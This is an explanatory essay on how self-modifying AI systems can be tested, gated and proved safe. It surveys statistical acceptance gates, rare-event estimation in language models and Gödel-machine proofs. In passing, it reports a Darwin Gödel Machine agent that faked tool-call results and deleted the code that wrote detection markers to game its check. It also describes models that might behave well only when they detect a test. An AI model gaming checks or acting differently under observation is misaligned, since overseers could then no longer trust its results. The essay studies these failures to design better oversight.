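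In the same article, they gave more weight to the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it contains no relevant fault. This matters greatly over a distant horizon, as it did for the gate that was 90% likely to have no flaw. Under the ignorant prior, the probability of survival shrinks towards zero as t grows, but a perfect program survives over any horizon, as long as its code and the conditions it depends on stay the same. Sampling alone can hardly show that a program is perfect, because one that fails once in a trillion runs produces the same test results. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a proof.

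### When the trials do not resemble the future

All these calculations assume that trials are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. Independence means the result of one trial does not change the probabilities for another. Identical distribution means every trial comes from the same source of situations. The inference also requires that the situations met in real use come from that source. One participant in the 2013 exchange pointed out that even with 10^100 samples, the guarantee is only as strong as one's belief that the samples come from the same distribution as the real world.

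Distribution shift can invalidate a conclusion that was correct when the testers reached it. Suppose the archive program loses a file whenever somebody renames a folder during a backup, which happens in one test run in ten million. After three million clean runs, the testers conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, and they are right. Then the company opens an office in another time zone, where people work while the backups run. Somebody now renames a folder during a backup in one run out of a hundred, so the failure rate is 100,000 times what it was, even though the program hasn't changed.

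A sample is effectively smaller than it looks when its trials depend on one another. Suppose testers build 10,000 simulated archives from ten templates, and a fault appears only in archives with a feature that 10% of possible templates have. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten templates has the feature, in which case the whole test would miss the fault. If each archive were designed separately, that chance would be negligible.

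Systems that check one another have the same problem. Three separately written programs could vote on every output, so that the system fails only if at least two of them are wrong together. If each fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, the voting system fails about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli showed how much this figure depends on assuming independence. At one execution per second, independence gives a failure probability of about 10^−8 per hour, but without it the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts. The experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input is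 evidence that the next will fail on it too. Independence is even less plausible when an AI checks its own successor, because the two may share most of their code or training.

The system under test can also influence the test. If the archive program frees space quickly, employees may start to store larger files, and the program then faces archives unlike those in the simulation. A system that can tell a test from real use is more troubling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses the possibility that a model might look for clues about whether it is in training or in deployment and behave well only in training. If such a model recognised every test, it would pass them all, however many were run. If it mistook one test in a thousand for real use, and misbehaved each time, 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of catching it.

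Some statistical tests don't require the i.i.d. assumption, but each needs another assumption instead. Testers can allow for distribution shift if they know that no situation will become more than k times as common as in the tests, since the failure rate then rises at most k-fold. In the backup example, k would have to be 100,000, which nobody would have guessed in advance. Other methods assume that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of past and future cases is equally probable. This is implausible for a chain of modifications, where each version is built from the previous one.

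Hoeffding's inequality also has a version for dependent trials. It compares the average score with the average of the expected scores at each trial, given all the earlier trials. 1.15 million trials are still enough for an accuracy of 0.01 at a confidence of 1 − 10^−100. But the conclusion now covers only the trials that the testers ran. To extend it to next year's trials, they must assume that next year's expected scores will be similar, which is in doubt.

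### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for models that behave well only in training. Testers would choose a source of inputs that has some chance, however small, of producing any input the model might meet in use. They would also define catastrophe so strictly that the model could not cause one by accident. Then they would estimate the probability of catastrophe over that source. That probability might be far too small to measure by direct sampling, so the proposal depends on methods that can estimate probabilities below 1/n from n trials.

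Wu and Hilton tested such methods on a problem whose right answers they could find by brute force. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of text. They asked how often a model would rate a particular token (a word or fragment of a word) as the most likely continuation. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero.

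One approach, *importance sampling*, makes the rare event common in testing and then corrects the estimate. In the backup example, testers could have somebody rename a folder during the backup in half of all trials instead of one in ten million. They would then count each lost file as one five-millionth of a loss. A thousand trials would produce about 500 losses and the correct estimate of one in ten million. But the testers have to know, or find out, which situations to make more common. Wu and Hilton's methods search for them by calculating how changes to the input affect the model's score for the target token. If the search finds nothing, the estimate is zero, as with plain sampling.

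Their other approach needs no example of the failure. It divides the model's internal state, just before the output, into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then combines each recorded first part with each recorded second part, so that 65,536 real states give 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the target token. The method gains these extra states by treating the two parts as independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In the archive program, a loss might require both an outdated index and two simultaneous deletions. If each occurs in one run in a thousand and they are independent, both will occur together in one run in a million. If busy days cause both, the rate could be close to one in a thousand.

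Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. A simple bell-curve fit did barely better than guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton still thought the recombination idea worth pursuing, because searching for examples is sometimes hopeless. They mention a program that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A hidden trigger in an AI system might be just as hard to find. The experiment is far from testing such a case, since it covers only single tokens and sources that choose each input token independently, whereas a dangerous plan might take thousands of steps.

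In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so returns zero. They also report that the recombination method tends to overestimate rare events, because the two parts of the internal state are not independent. Their criticism of the original scoring matters more for practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before comparing the methods, and someone testing a real system does not have those probabilities.

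Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. It estimates the probability of getting part of the way, then the probability of getting further from there, and multiplies the results, so eight stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in 100 million. On the same kind of small models, this was often more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better, since its overestimates were the safer kind of error. The staged method also relies on a fitted description of which internal states are typical, and if that description is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

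Researchers have started to apply rare-event sampling to larger models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw text only from the original model but regularly shift computation towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, which they identify from the model's internal state. On safety-related tasks, they report more efficient and more reliable estimates than direct sampling, for both small models and modern large ones. This makes the method more practical than its predecessors, but it still estimates how one fixed model behaves under conditions the testers chose.

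### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

A developer may also want to know how a model that has answered a thousand queries safely will behave over a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study this using the *elicitation probability* of a query, the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. Even when every answer in a test is harmless, the elicitation probability may be 10^−12 for one query and 10^−4 for another. The largest of these probabilities give information about how high they might be in a bigger set of queries.

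The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the largest probability by a constant. For example, if the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst in a thousand has 10^−4, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the worst in 100,000.

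Most of their tests used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. They report that 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more. The method underestimated the risk, which would give a developer false reassurance, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

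Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no instruction in the test sample raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5, their forecast of the highest such probability in the larger set was off by 0.14 on average. They caution that answers to these questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

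These forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Going from a thousand queries to the 60 billion trials in the calculation above would mean extrapolating by almost eight. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to deployments of realistic size, because this requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They may be right, but Butler and Finelli also extended their straight line only a little on a logarithmic plot, and nobody could check whether it held at the far end.

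*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes two ways the line can mislead. First, the tail may not be straight, as with bell curves and several other common distributions. Second, the test may miss a whole kind of task that appears in use, even without any distribution shift. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none, while 100,000 queries in use would include about ten. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast may be far too low. The paper also gives an example with natural prompts in which the highest scores in use lay above the line.

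*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It uses risk estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the probability of meeting a query above a given level of harm in the remaining 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But the remainder was only a little over twice the size of the sample, and the whole set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. Predicting the risk in a set a thousand times larger than the sample, or from a new kind of query, is much harder.

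Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and all their forecasts concern more queries to the same model. A modification replaces the model and therefore the elicitation probabilities used to fit the line. They do suggest monitoring a system in service by treating the highest elicitation probability so far as a warning and updating the forecasts as evidence arrives. Operators of a self-modifying system could measure a thousand queries again after each modification and check whether the worst scores were rising. This might reveal a gradual decline before it caused any harm. If a single modification sharply raised the risk, the measurement could help only if operators made it before installing the new version, as part of the gate.

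## Accepting modifications by statistical test

Measuring a new version before installing it helps only if there is a rule for deciding which results are good enough. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own program, guided by benchmark scores. The name refers to Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine, but Zhang and colleagues used tests because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that a change is useful.

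Their machine starts with one agent, which has a fixed language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the machine picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then tries ten programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, another 50. It joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

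The best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The lenient archive helped because the best SWE-bench agent's lineage includes two drops in score, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have blocked it.

Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates progress. If 80 agents each had a 20% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the luckiest would probably solve about a third of the tasks. Luck can't explain most of the gain here, because the best SWE-bench agent also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, which weren't used to select it. But luck could easily determine whether a single modification that improves the score by a point or two looks good or bad.

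In another experiment, the machine raised its score without doing the intended task. The language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results, such as a report that all tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues asked the machine to fix this. The agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever it really used a tool, and a checking function searched the model's own text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. After two modifications, one agent reached the perfect score by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The check then found no markers, but the imaginary tool calls continued. The checking function was hidden from the agents, but it depended on markers from code that they could edit.

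### Sharing out an error budget

Better statistics can limit the influence of luck, though they can't stop an agent from deleting markers. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Statistical Gödel Machine, which accepts a candidate only on strong evidence that its average score is higher than the incumbent's. Over an unlimited series of tests, it also limits the probability of *ever* making a false acceptance, which means installing a candidate whose true average is no higher than the incumbent's. This is different from installing a candidate that violates a specification, unless the score measures exactly such violations.

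In the current version, each test follows the same steps:

1. Freeze the candidate and the incumbent, and fix the scoring rule and the test.
2. Reserve a share of the error budget. If the total budget is δ, the kth test may use δ/[k(k+1)], and gets no refund if the candidate fails.
3. Gather fresh evidence by running both versions on the same newly drawn tasks and recording the difference in score for each pair of runs.
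4. Install the candidate if the evidence passes the threshold for that share. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

The tester should draw new tasks for the final test after the generator has chosen which variant to submit. Suppose the generator instead tries 100 useless variants on the test itself, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, and submits the one that did best. The chance that at least one passes is over 99%. On new tasks, the submitted variant would have only a 5% chance of passing. The generator may still use a quick screening test to decide which candidates to submit, provided that the final test excludes the screening results.

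The total risk follows from a short calculation. Let Aₖ be the event that test k makes a false acceptance. A valid test gives Aₖ a probability of at most δ/[k(k+1)], whatever happened in the earlier tests. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Hence

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) ≤ δ/2 + δ/6 + δ/12 + …

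Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the sum on the right is

δ[(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …] = δ,

because everything after the first 1 cancels. With δ = 0.05, the first test may err with a probability of 2.5%, the tenth with 0.045% and the millionth with 5 × 10^−14.

This bound holds even if the tests are not independent. In the 2013 exchanges about Yudkowsky's argument, one participant doubted that anything would drive the risks down in a self-modifying system. Here the designer drives them down by requiring more evidence at each successive test.

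### Evidence as a bet

One way to measure the evidence is to bet against the hypothesis that the candidate is no better. A tester starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each pair of runs, she stakes a fraction λ of her money on the candidate. If the candidate beats the incumbent by X points, on a scale from −1 to 1, the result multiplies her money by 1 + λX. After n pairs she has

(1 + λ₁X₁)(1 + λ₂X₂)…(1 + λₙXₙ).

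If the candidate is no better, X is zero or less on average, so the tester can't expect to make money however she sets her stakes from past results. Her money is then a supermartingale, the kind of quantity that Steinhardt preferred to logical proof. By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. So the gate can accept a candidate when the money reaches 1/α, which is 40 for the first test. The tester may check her money after every pair and stop as soon as it is high enough. With an ordinary test of fixed size, such repeated checking would give a candidate that is no better extra chances to pass.

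With λ = 0.2, every complete win multiplies the money by 1.2. The required sum rises from 40 on the first test to 20 trillion on the millionth, but the money grows exponentially with consecutive wins. A candidate could therefore pass the first test with 21 wins in a row, the tenth with 43 and the millionth with 168.

The October 2025 version of *SGM* carried the money over from one candidate to the next. As its algorithm was written, a very good candidate could have left enough money for a bad one to pass immediately. In the current version's experiments, every candidate starts with one unit.

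### What a test costs

The cost of a test is easier to calculate with Hoeffding's inequality. If the difference in score lies between −1 and 1, a test with error probability α accepts when the average difference over n pairs exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n). A candidate whose true gain is g passes with a probability of at least 1 − β if

n ≥ 2(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²/g².

The term with α accounts for the chance that a useless candidate scores well by luck, and the term with β for the chance that a good one scores badly. With δ = 0.05, a gain of 0.01 and a 90% chance of recognising it, the sufficient sample size in *SGM* is about 240,000 pairs for the first test, 1 million for the millionth and 1.3 million for the billionth. It grows this slowly because the formula uses only the logarithm of the error probability, as with the confidence level in ordinary testing.

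The number of pairs needed grows as 1/g², where g is the gain, so small gains require many more pairs. A score between 0 and 1 has room for at most 100 successive gains of 0.01. If a system makes a million real improvements on such a score, they can average no more than one millionth each, and confirming a gain of that size at the millionth test would take about 10^14 pairs. A system can therefore test a long series of attempted improvements, but it cannot feasibly confirm a long series of successful ones unless it moves on to new objectives.

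Rare catastrophes cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a new storage routine raises the archive program's average score by 0.01 because it frees space sooner, but also loses the last copy of a file once in a million runs. If a run with a loss scores zero, the losses lower the average by at most one millionth. The gate would accept the routine, which is the correct decision by the chosen measure. The designers could make a loss count a million times as much as an ordinary failure, but the test needs a fixed range of scores, so they would have to divide all scores by a million. The ordinary gain would shrink to 10^−8, and the test would require a trillion times as many pairs.

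They could test for lost files separately, but because the losses are so rare, that would again take millions of clean runs. An error budget limits how often the gate is wrong about an average, but not how bad the accepted candidate's worst runs are. Wu and colleagues say that their result does not bound catastrophic losses.

### Simulated and real modifications

To find out how often each rule errs, Wu and colleagues used a problem small enough to compute every true score. The system approximates 36 integrals and can modify how finely it divides the interval. Its score is the share of integrals that it gets right to within a set tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, the results were:

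| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a quick screening | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Confirm each candidate with a separate 5% test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Confirm with a shared error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Every run with a false acceptance under quick screening included a truly harmful modification. Yet the final score was less than two points lower, because much of the damage was repaired in later rounds. The shared error budget required nine times as many pairs as screening and did no better than separate tests. With a tolerance of 0.0001, there were no false acceptances under any rule, and the three rules that tested candidates all reached 60.96%, so the additional evidence did not help. An absence of errors in 2,000 runs is still compatible with an error rate of up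 to about 0.19% per run.

A second simulation mixed good, useless and harmful candidates. Separate tests made a false acceptance in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for the shared budget. Nearly all the errors that the budget prevented were acceptances of useless modifications rather than harmful ones. Preventing them may still be useful, since the modification that weakened the archive program's gate had no visible effect either. But the budget also blocked good candidates. When the largest available gain was 0.10, it accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests. At the tenth confirmation, a gain of 0.10 had only a 4.6% chance of passing. This was partly because the stake was too high for so small a gain, but no test limited to the same 512 observations could have raised the chance above 14.6%.

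The main advantage of the shared budget becomes clear only over many more than forty rounds. If a billion useless candidates were each tested separately at the 5% level, up to 50 million could pass, whereas the shared budget would keep the chance of any passing to at most 5%.

The current version of *SGM* also claims less than the October 2025 version, which reported a certified gain of 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, an image-recognition benchmark. Wu and colleagues now say that this figure came from a different baseline comparison, and that 30 matched pairs give a gain of 1.5 points. They no longer count the CIFAR-100 gain, or the reported successes on the simpler CIFAR-10 benchmark and on a simulated moon landing, as certified improvements, because the published bounds do not support accepting those modifications.

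A new experiment with an image classifier replaces them, and in it the gate made two decisions. The first candidate scored 11.9 points higher than the incumbent on 25,000 draws from a pool of test images, and the gate installed it. The second scored 0.4 points higher than its parent during development. In confirmation, it was right and its parent wrong 401 times, while the reverse happened 405 times, so the gate kept the parent. The experiment shows that the procedure can run inside a real training loop, but two decisions provide almost no evidence about its error rate over a long chain of modifications.

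### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

A gate that almost never errs may accept very few modifications, and some theorems make this trade-off between total risk and improvement exact. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method with a less strict goal. It limits the expected *proportion* of accepted modifications that are unacceptably bad, meaning that they lower the true average score by at least a tolerance ε. If a system accepts 100 modifications and five are bad, the proportion is only 5%, even though the gate has made five false acceptances. This goal is reasonable when later modifications can repair the damage, but not when one bad modification could be catastrophic.

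TRUST has a total budget q for the expected proportion of accepted modifications that are bad. A test with error probability α reduces the budget by α/(R + 1), where R is the number of modifications already accepted. With q = 0.30 and equal shares over 30 rounds, each test may use 0.01, so the first has an error probability of 1%. After nine acceptances, a test could have an error probability of 10%, unless a separate cap on α prevents it, because a bad tenth acceptance adds at most a tenth to the final proportion. The reductions never total more than q, so the expected proportion of bad acceptances never exceeds q. A language model gives larger shares to promising candidates. It does this before the test, so its poor judgement can waste the budget but can't invalidate the guarantee.

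TRUST draws its test tasks from a fixed pool and returns them afterwards, so later candidates may become fitted to the pool. Its guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how much this can help a bad candidate. Gao and colleagues used ε = 0.10 and a correction strength β = 0.01. With these values, if a candidate's true loss is ten points or more, its expected loss on a reused task must still be at least eight points. A generator that had memorised the answers would break this assumption. The paper offers no way to determine the right β from data. In one setting, the share of accepted modifications that brought no improvement was 23% with no correction, 10% with β = 0.01 and zero with β = 0.03.

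Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that modify their own *harness*, the prompts, memory, tools and workflow around a fixed language model. They used two models and three benchmarks: HotpotQA and DROP, which test question answering, and APPS, which consists of programming problems. Each of the six combinations had five runs of 30 rounds, with 200 tasks for validation and 300 for the final measurement. The measured share of bad acceptances includes every accepted modification that failed to improve the score, however small the loss. The averages over the six combinations are:

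| Gate | Share of bad acceptances | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher validation score | 45.59% | 23.6 |
| Separate test for each candidate (PACE) | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Error budget as in *SGM*, Hoeffding test | 0% | 2.8 |
| Error budget as in *SGM*, variance-based test | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.84 |

The *SGM* gates accepted a total of three modifications across their 60 runs, which is unsurprising with so few tasks. With δ = 0.05 and 200 pairs, a Hoeffding test accepts the first candidate only if it appears more than 19 percentage points better, and the tenth only if more than 28.

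TRUST clearly reduced bad acceptances, but its advantage in final gain was small. Accepting any higher score came within about 1.2 points of TRUST's final gain on average, though the largest drop during a run averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. The 2.78% figure is also less precise than it looks, because the reported averages and standard errors imply that only two of the 30 TRUST runs contained any bad acceptance. The proven guarantee is far weaker than the measured result. With q = 0.30 and ε = 0.10, it allows three in ten accepted modifications to lose ten points or more.

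### Decline in tolerable steps

A tolerance for small losses can let a system decline without making an unacceptable modification. If ten successive modifications each lose nine points, TRUST's guarantee still holds, because no single loss exceeds the ten-point tolerance. Nothing like this happened in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*, and it can occur when regulators approve each new treatment because it is not much worse than the one before. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studies the same danger in medical software that learns from new data. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed that manufacturers describe in advance the types of modification they planned and the procedure they would use to keep the device safe and effective.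 Such a procedure is a gate in the sense used here, and the manufacturer could apply it many times without a new review.

In the paper's simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly when the approval policy had no guaranteed error rate. Two policies that guarantee a limit on the number or ratio of bad approvals kept it under control and still approved most of the useful modifications. They compare each candidate with models approved earlier, not only with its immediate predecessor. If the archive program may lose half a point relative to the incumbent at each modification, it can lose ten points in 20 modifications. Applying the same half-point allowance relative to the original version limits the total loss to half a point.

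A gate that requires a strict improvement each time, as *SGM* does, also prevents this decline in the average. But a follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that the earlier kind of error control holds only if the data are independent and identically distributed the whole time the gate is in use. In a hospital, the patients, equipment and treatments may all change in that time. The manufacturer may also respond to past results by changing how it generates modifications.

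### Two frameworks for self-modifying agents

An agent's average can rise while it gets worse at tasks it used to do well. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, earlier called *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*, therefore judge a candidate separately on the tasks that the incumbent fails and on those where it succeeds. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, L the candidate's contribution to the overall average from the failed tasks, and D the average size of its changes on the others. In the worst case, all those changes are losses, so the total gain is at least

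L − (1 − Z)D.

For example, suppose the incumbent fails 30% of tasks and the candidate scores 0.10 higher on them, which raises the overall average by 0.03. If the candidate's scores on the other 70% differ from the incumbent's by 0.02 on average, they can lower the overall average by at most 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, so the net gain is at least 0.016. The gate measures these quantities on sampled tasks, subtracts allowances for measurement error, and accepts the candidate only if the result is still positive.

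The framework also has an error budget for a run of fixed length. If the error probabilities of the individual steps add up to at most 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that the total improvement is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each acceptance. As in *SGM*, the steps need not be independent. If users' tasks change, the theory subtracts the accumulated change in the task distribution from the guaranteed total, so enough change can cancel the guarantee.

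The worst-case assumption puts a ceiling on the agent's performance. With a permitted change of 0.02 and a total measurement allowance of 0.02, the gate can accept no further modifications once the agent's average reaches about 0.96, when it fails 4% of its tasks. Cai and colleagues raise the ceiling with a second rule that estimates the candidate's actual losses. They also construct a case in which a successful first modification leaves the agent unable to generate another that meets the requirements. A gate that tests only task performance would not detect this, because the ability to produce good successors is a separate property.

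*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents the other framework, SEA. SEA keeps the language model fixed and allows modifications only to the harness and to a small component that chooses among written strategy instructions. Every modification must pass a statistical test that remains valid even when results are checked continuously, and SEA logs each decision with its share of the error budget. The test for harness modifications builds on *SGM*, with additions for data that change over time or in response to the agent.

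Sengupta explicitly treats it as an open conjecture that the theorems SEA borrows hold for a self-modifying agent. The theorems assume that the tasks and the evaluator come from outside the learner, but a self-modifying agent may influence both. Their conclusions may still be true in that case, but the proofs no longer give grounds for relying on them. The experiments don't settle the question either. On 52 programming tasks, SEA's mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in a single run each. The live runs omitted the gate for harness modifications because it took too long, so these gains are not evidence about the gate's safety.

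### A fixed objective, fresh data and a protected layer

An error budget can protect a long chain only if all the tests measure progress towards the same objective. If each accepted version has a higher average score than the one before, and the scoring rule never changes, then the last version is better than the first. This doesn't follow if the system may also revise the scoring rule. Pu and colleagues point out that higher scores may then reflect a change in what the evaluation measures, and that even without such a change, scores can rise while true performance falls. The budget also doesn't help if the objective was wrong from the start. In the archive example, the gate would keep accepting faster storage routines that occasionally lose a file.

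Fresh data are hard to supply. In the *SGM* image experiment, the tester drew new samples for each decision, but always from the same pool of about 50,000 images. This is valid if the draws are random and made after the candidate is frozen. However, the guarantee then covers accuracy only on that pool, and a generator that receives enough feedback can learn the pool. New data from real use would avoid this, but they arrive only as fast as people use the system. If the system installs 500 successors over a weekend, there may not be 240,000 new pairs for each. Conditions may also change after a test. Wu and colleagues note that dividing time into periods with separate budgets doesn't solve this by itself, because each period still needs evidence that represents it.

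The system must also be unable to alter the test. The *protected verification layer* consists of the evaluator, the data and the record of the error budget. The system may not modify these, and the guarantee assumes they are correct. With such a layer, the archive program's twelfth modification could not have replaced the gate. But the layer must include everything the evaluator relies on. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's false success, the system could not alter the checking function, but it could alter the markers that the function searched for.

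*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) gives a practical example of such protection. The agent may rewrite its harness but cannot modify any of the safeguards, which include a fixed interface for running tasks, a check that rejects edits to anything except the harness, isolated environments, and a scan of the test runs for signs of cheating. The paper also recommends that people review the new code before anyone uses it.

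*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) is more permissive and allows some modifications to the evaluator if the evaluator's results differ from those of the real-world evaluation. This addresses a weakness of a fixed layer, which would preserve its designers' mistakes for the whole chain. But the paper requires different rules for modifying the definition of a correct result than for modifying the agent's guidance. An error budget can't supply those rules, because it limits mistakes only relative to an evaluator that is assumed to be correct. Whoever approves a new evaluator needs evidence from outside the old one, in this case the real-world results.

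## Accepting modifications by proof

A statistical acceptance test needs new evidence for each proposed modification, because each one produces a new program. A proof can avoid this need if it is about the rule for accepting modifications rather than any particular version of the AI.

Call a storage routine *careful* if it never removes the last readable copy of a file without the owner's request. The argument in four steps showed that P₀, the first version of the archive program, is careful as long as the disks behave as assumed. Suppose the checker installs a proposal only if a proof comes with it that the new storage routine is careful, and suppose that no modification can touch the checker. Then:

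1. P₀ is careful.
2. If Pₙ is careful, the checker replaces it only with a version that has a valid proof of carefulness, so Pₙ₊₁ is careful too.
3. Hence every version is careful.

This is mathematical induction, with modifications as the steps. The statement "every file has a readable copy unless its owner asked for its deletion" is an *invariant*. It holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it, so it holds at every later time.

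Installing a successor is also a step that the proofs must cover. Suppose P₇ counts copies on the disks before each deletion, and also keeps an index that it refreshes hourly and uses only for searches. The proposed P₈ counts copies in the index and updates it after every operation. P₈ is careful if the index is correct when it starts. But it inherits an index that may be an hour old, so its first deletion could destroy the last copy of a file, even though each version has a valid proof. The gate must therefore require a proof that the new version preserves the invariant from any state in which the old one might leave the disks and the index.

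A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a bad modification and *complete* if it never rejects a good one. The proof-checking gate is sound if its axioms are true, but it isn't complete, because it rejects every good program for which the generator finds no proof. Some of these programs have no proof, because of undecidability.

In return, the designers don't have to trust the generator. Although a proof may take great ingenuity to find, checking it only requires confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. A short program can do this no matter how clever or devious the generator becomes. In the story, the fortieth modification would have been rejected because its storage routine was not careful, so there could be no valid proof that it was.

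### Replacing the checker

A fixed proof checker keeps its inefficiencies as well as its designers' mistakes. If someone invents a notation that makes proofs a hundred times shorter, the fixed checker cannot check proofs written in it. A system that is allowed to replace its checker avoids this problem, but the old checker then needs a criterion for accepting the new one.

Every new gate should be *faithful* to the original gate, G₀, meaning that for everything the new gate accepts, there is a proof that G₀ would accept. The new gate does not have to read or produce that proof, so it may use any shortcut that keeps it faithful. Comparing every gate with G₀ avoids the circularity of defining a good gate as one that accepts only careful storage routines and good gates.

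Induction works here as well. Suppose Gₙ is faithful and accepts the claim that Gₙ₊₁ is faithful. Then G₀ would accept some proof of that claim, and if G₀ accepts only true claims, Gₙ₊₁ is faithful. The twelfth modification of the archive program would fail this test, because its faster gate accepts storage routines that rely on an outdated index, and G₀ would never accept a proof that those routines are careful.

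Every step of the argument assumes that G₀ accepts only true claims. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot in general prove this about itself, so the assumption must be justified in some other way.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the best-known design for a system that can replace all of its software, including its proof checker. The initial software runs an ordinary problem solver, which may perform poorly, alongside a program that searches for proofs that a rewrite would be useful. The designers supply a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

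The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware (how each instruction changes the memory), the costs and rewards, whatever the designers know about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the text of the initial software, and the utility function. Software can contain its own description without paradox, just as a program can print its own text. The machine can also read part of its memory and add the result to a proof as a timestamped observation, for instance that four particular bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555.

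The searcher runs *proof techniques*, small programs that write proofs, rather than listing proofs one after another. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation, so it can't write an invalid proof. The search runs in phases of about 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on, and divides the time in each phase among the techniques according to a probability that is lower for longer techniques.

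Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. In a language with 16 instructions, a technique of five instructions has a probability of about one in a million. If it needs a thousand steps to write its proof, the search reaches that proof after roughly two billion steps, which a modern computer can easily run. A technique of fifty instructions that also needs a thousand steps would take more than 10^63 steps to reach.

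The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

u(switch to the new program) > u(keep the present program),

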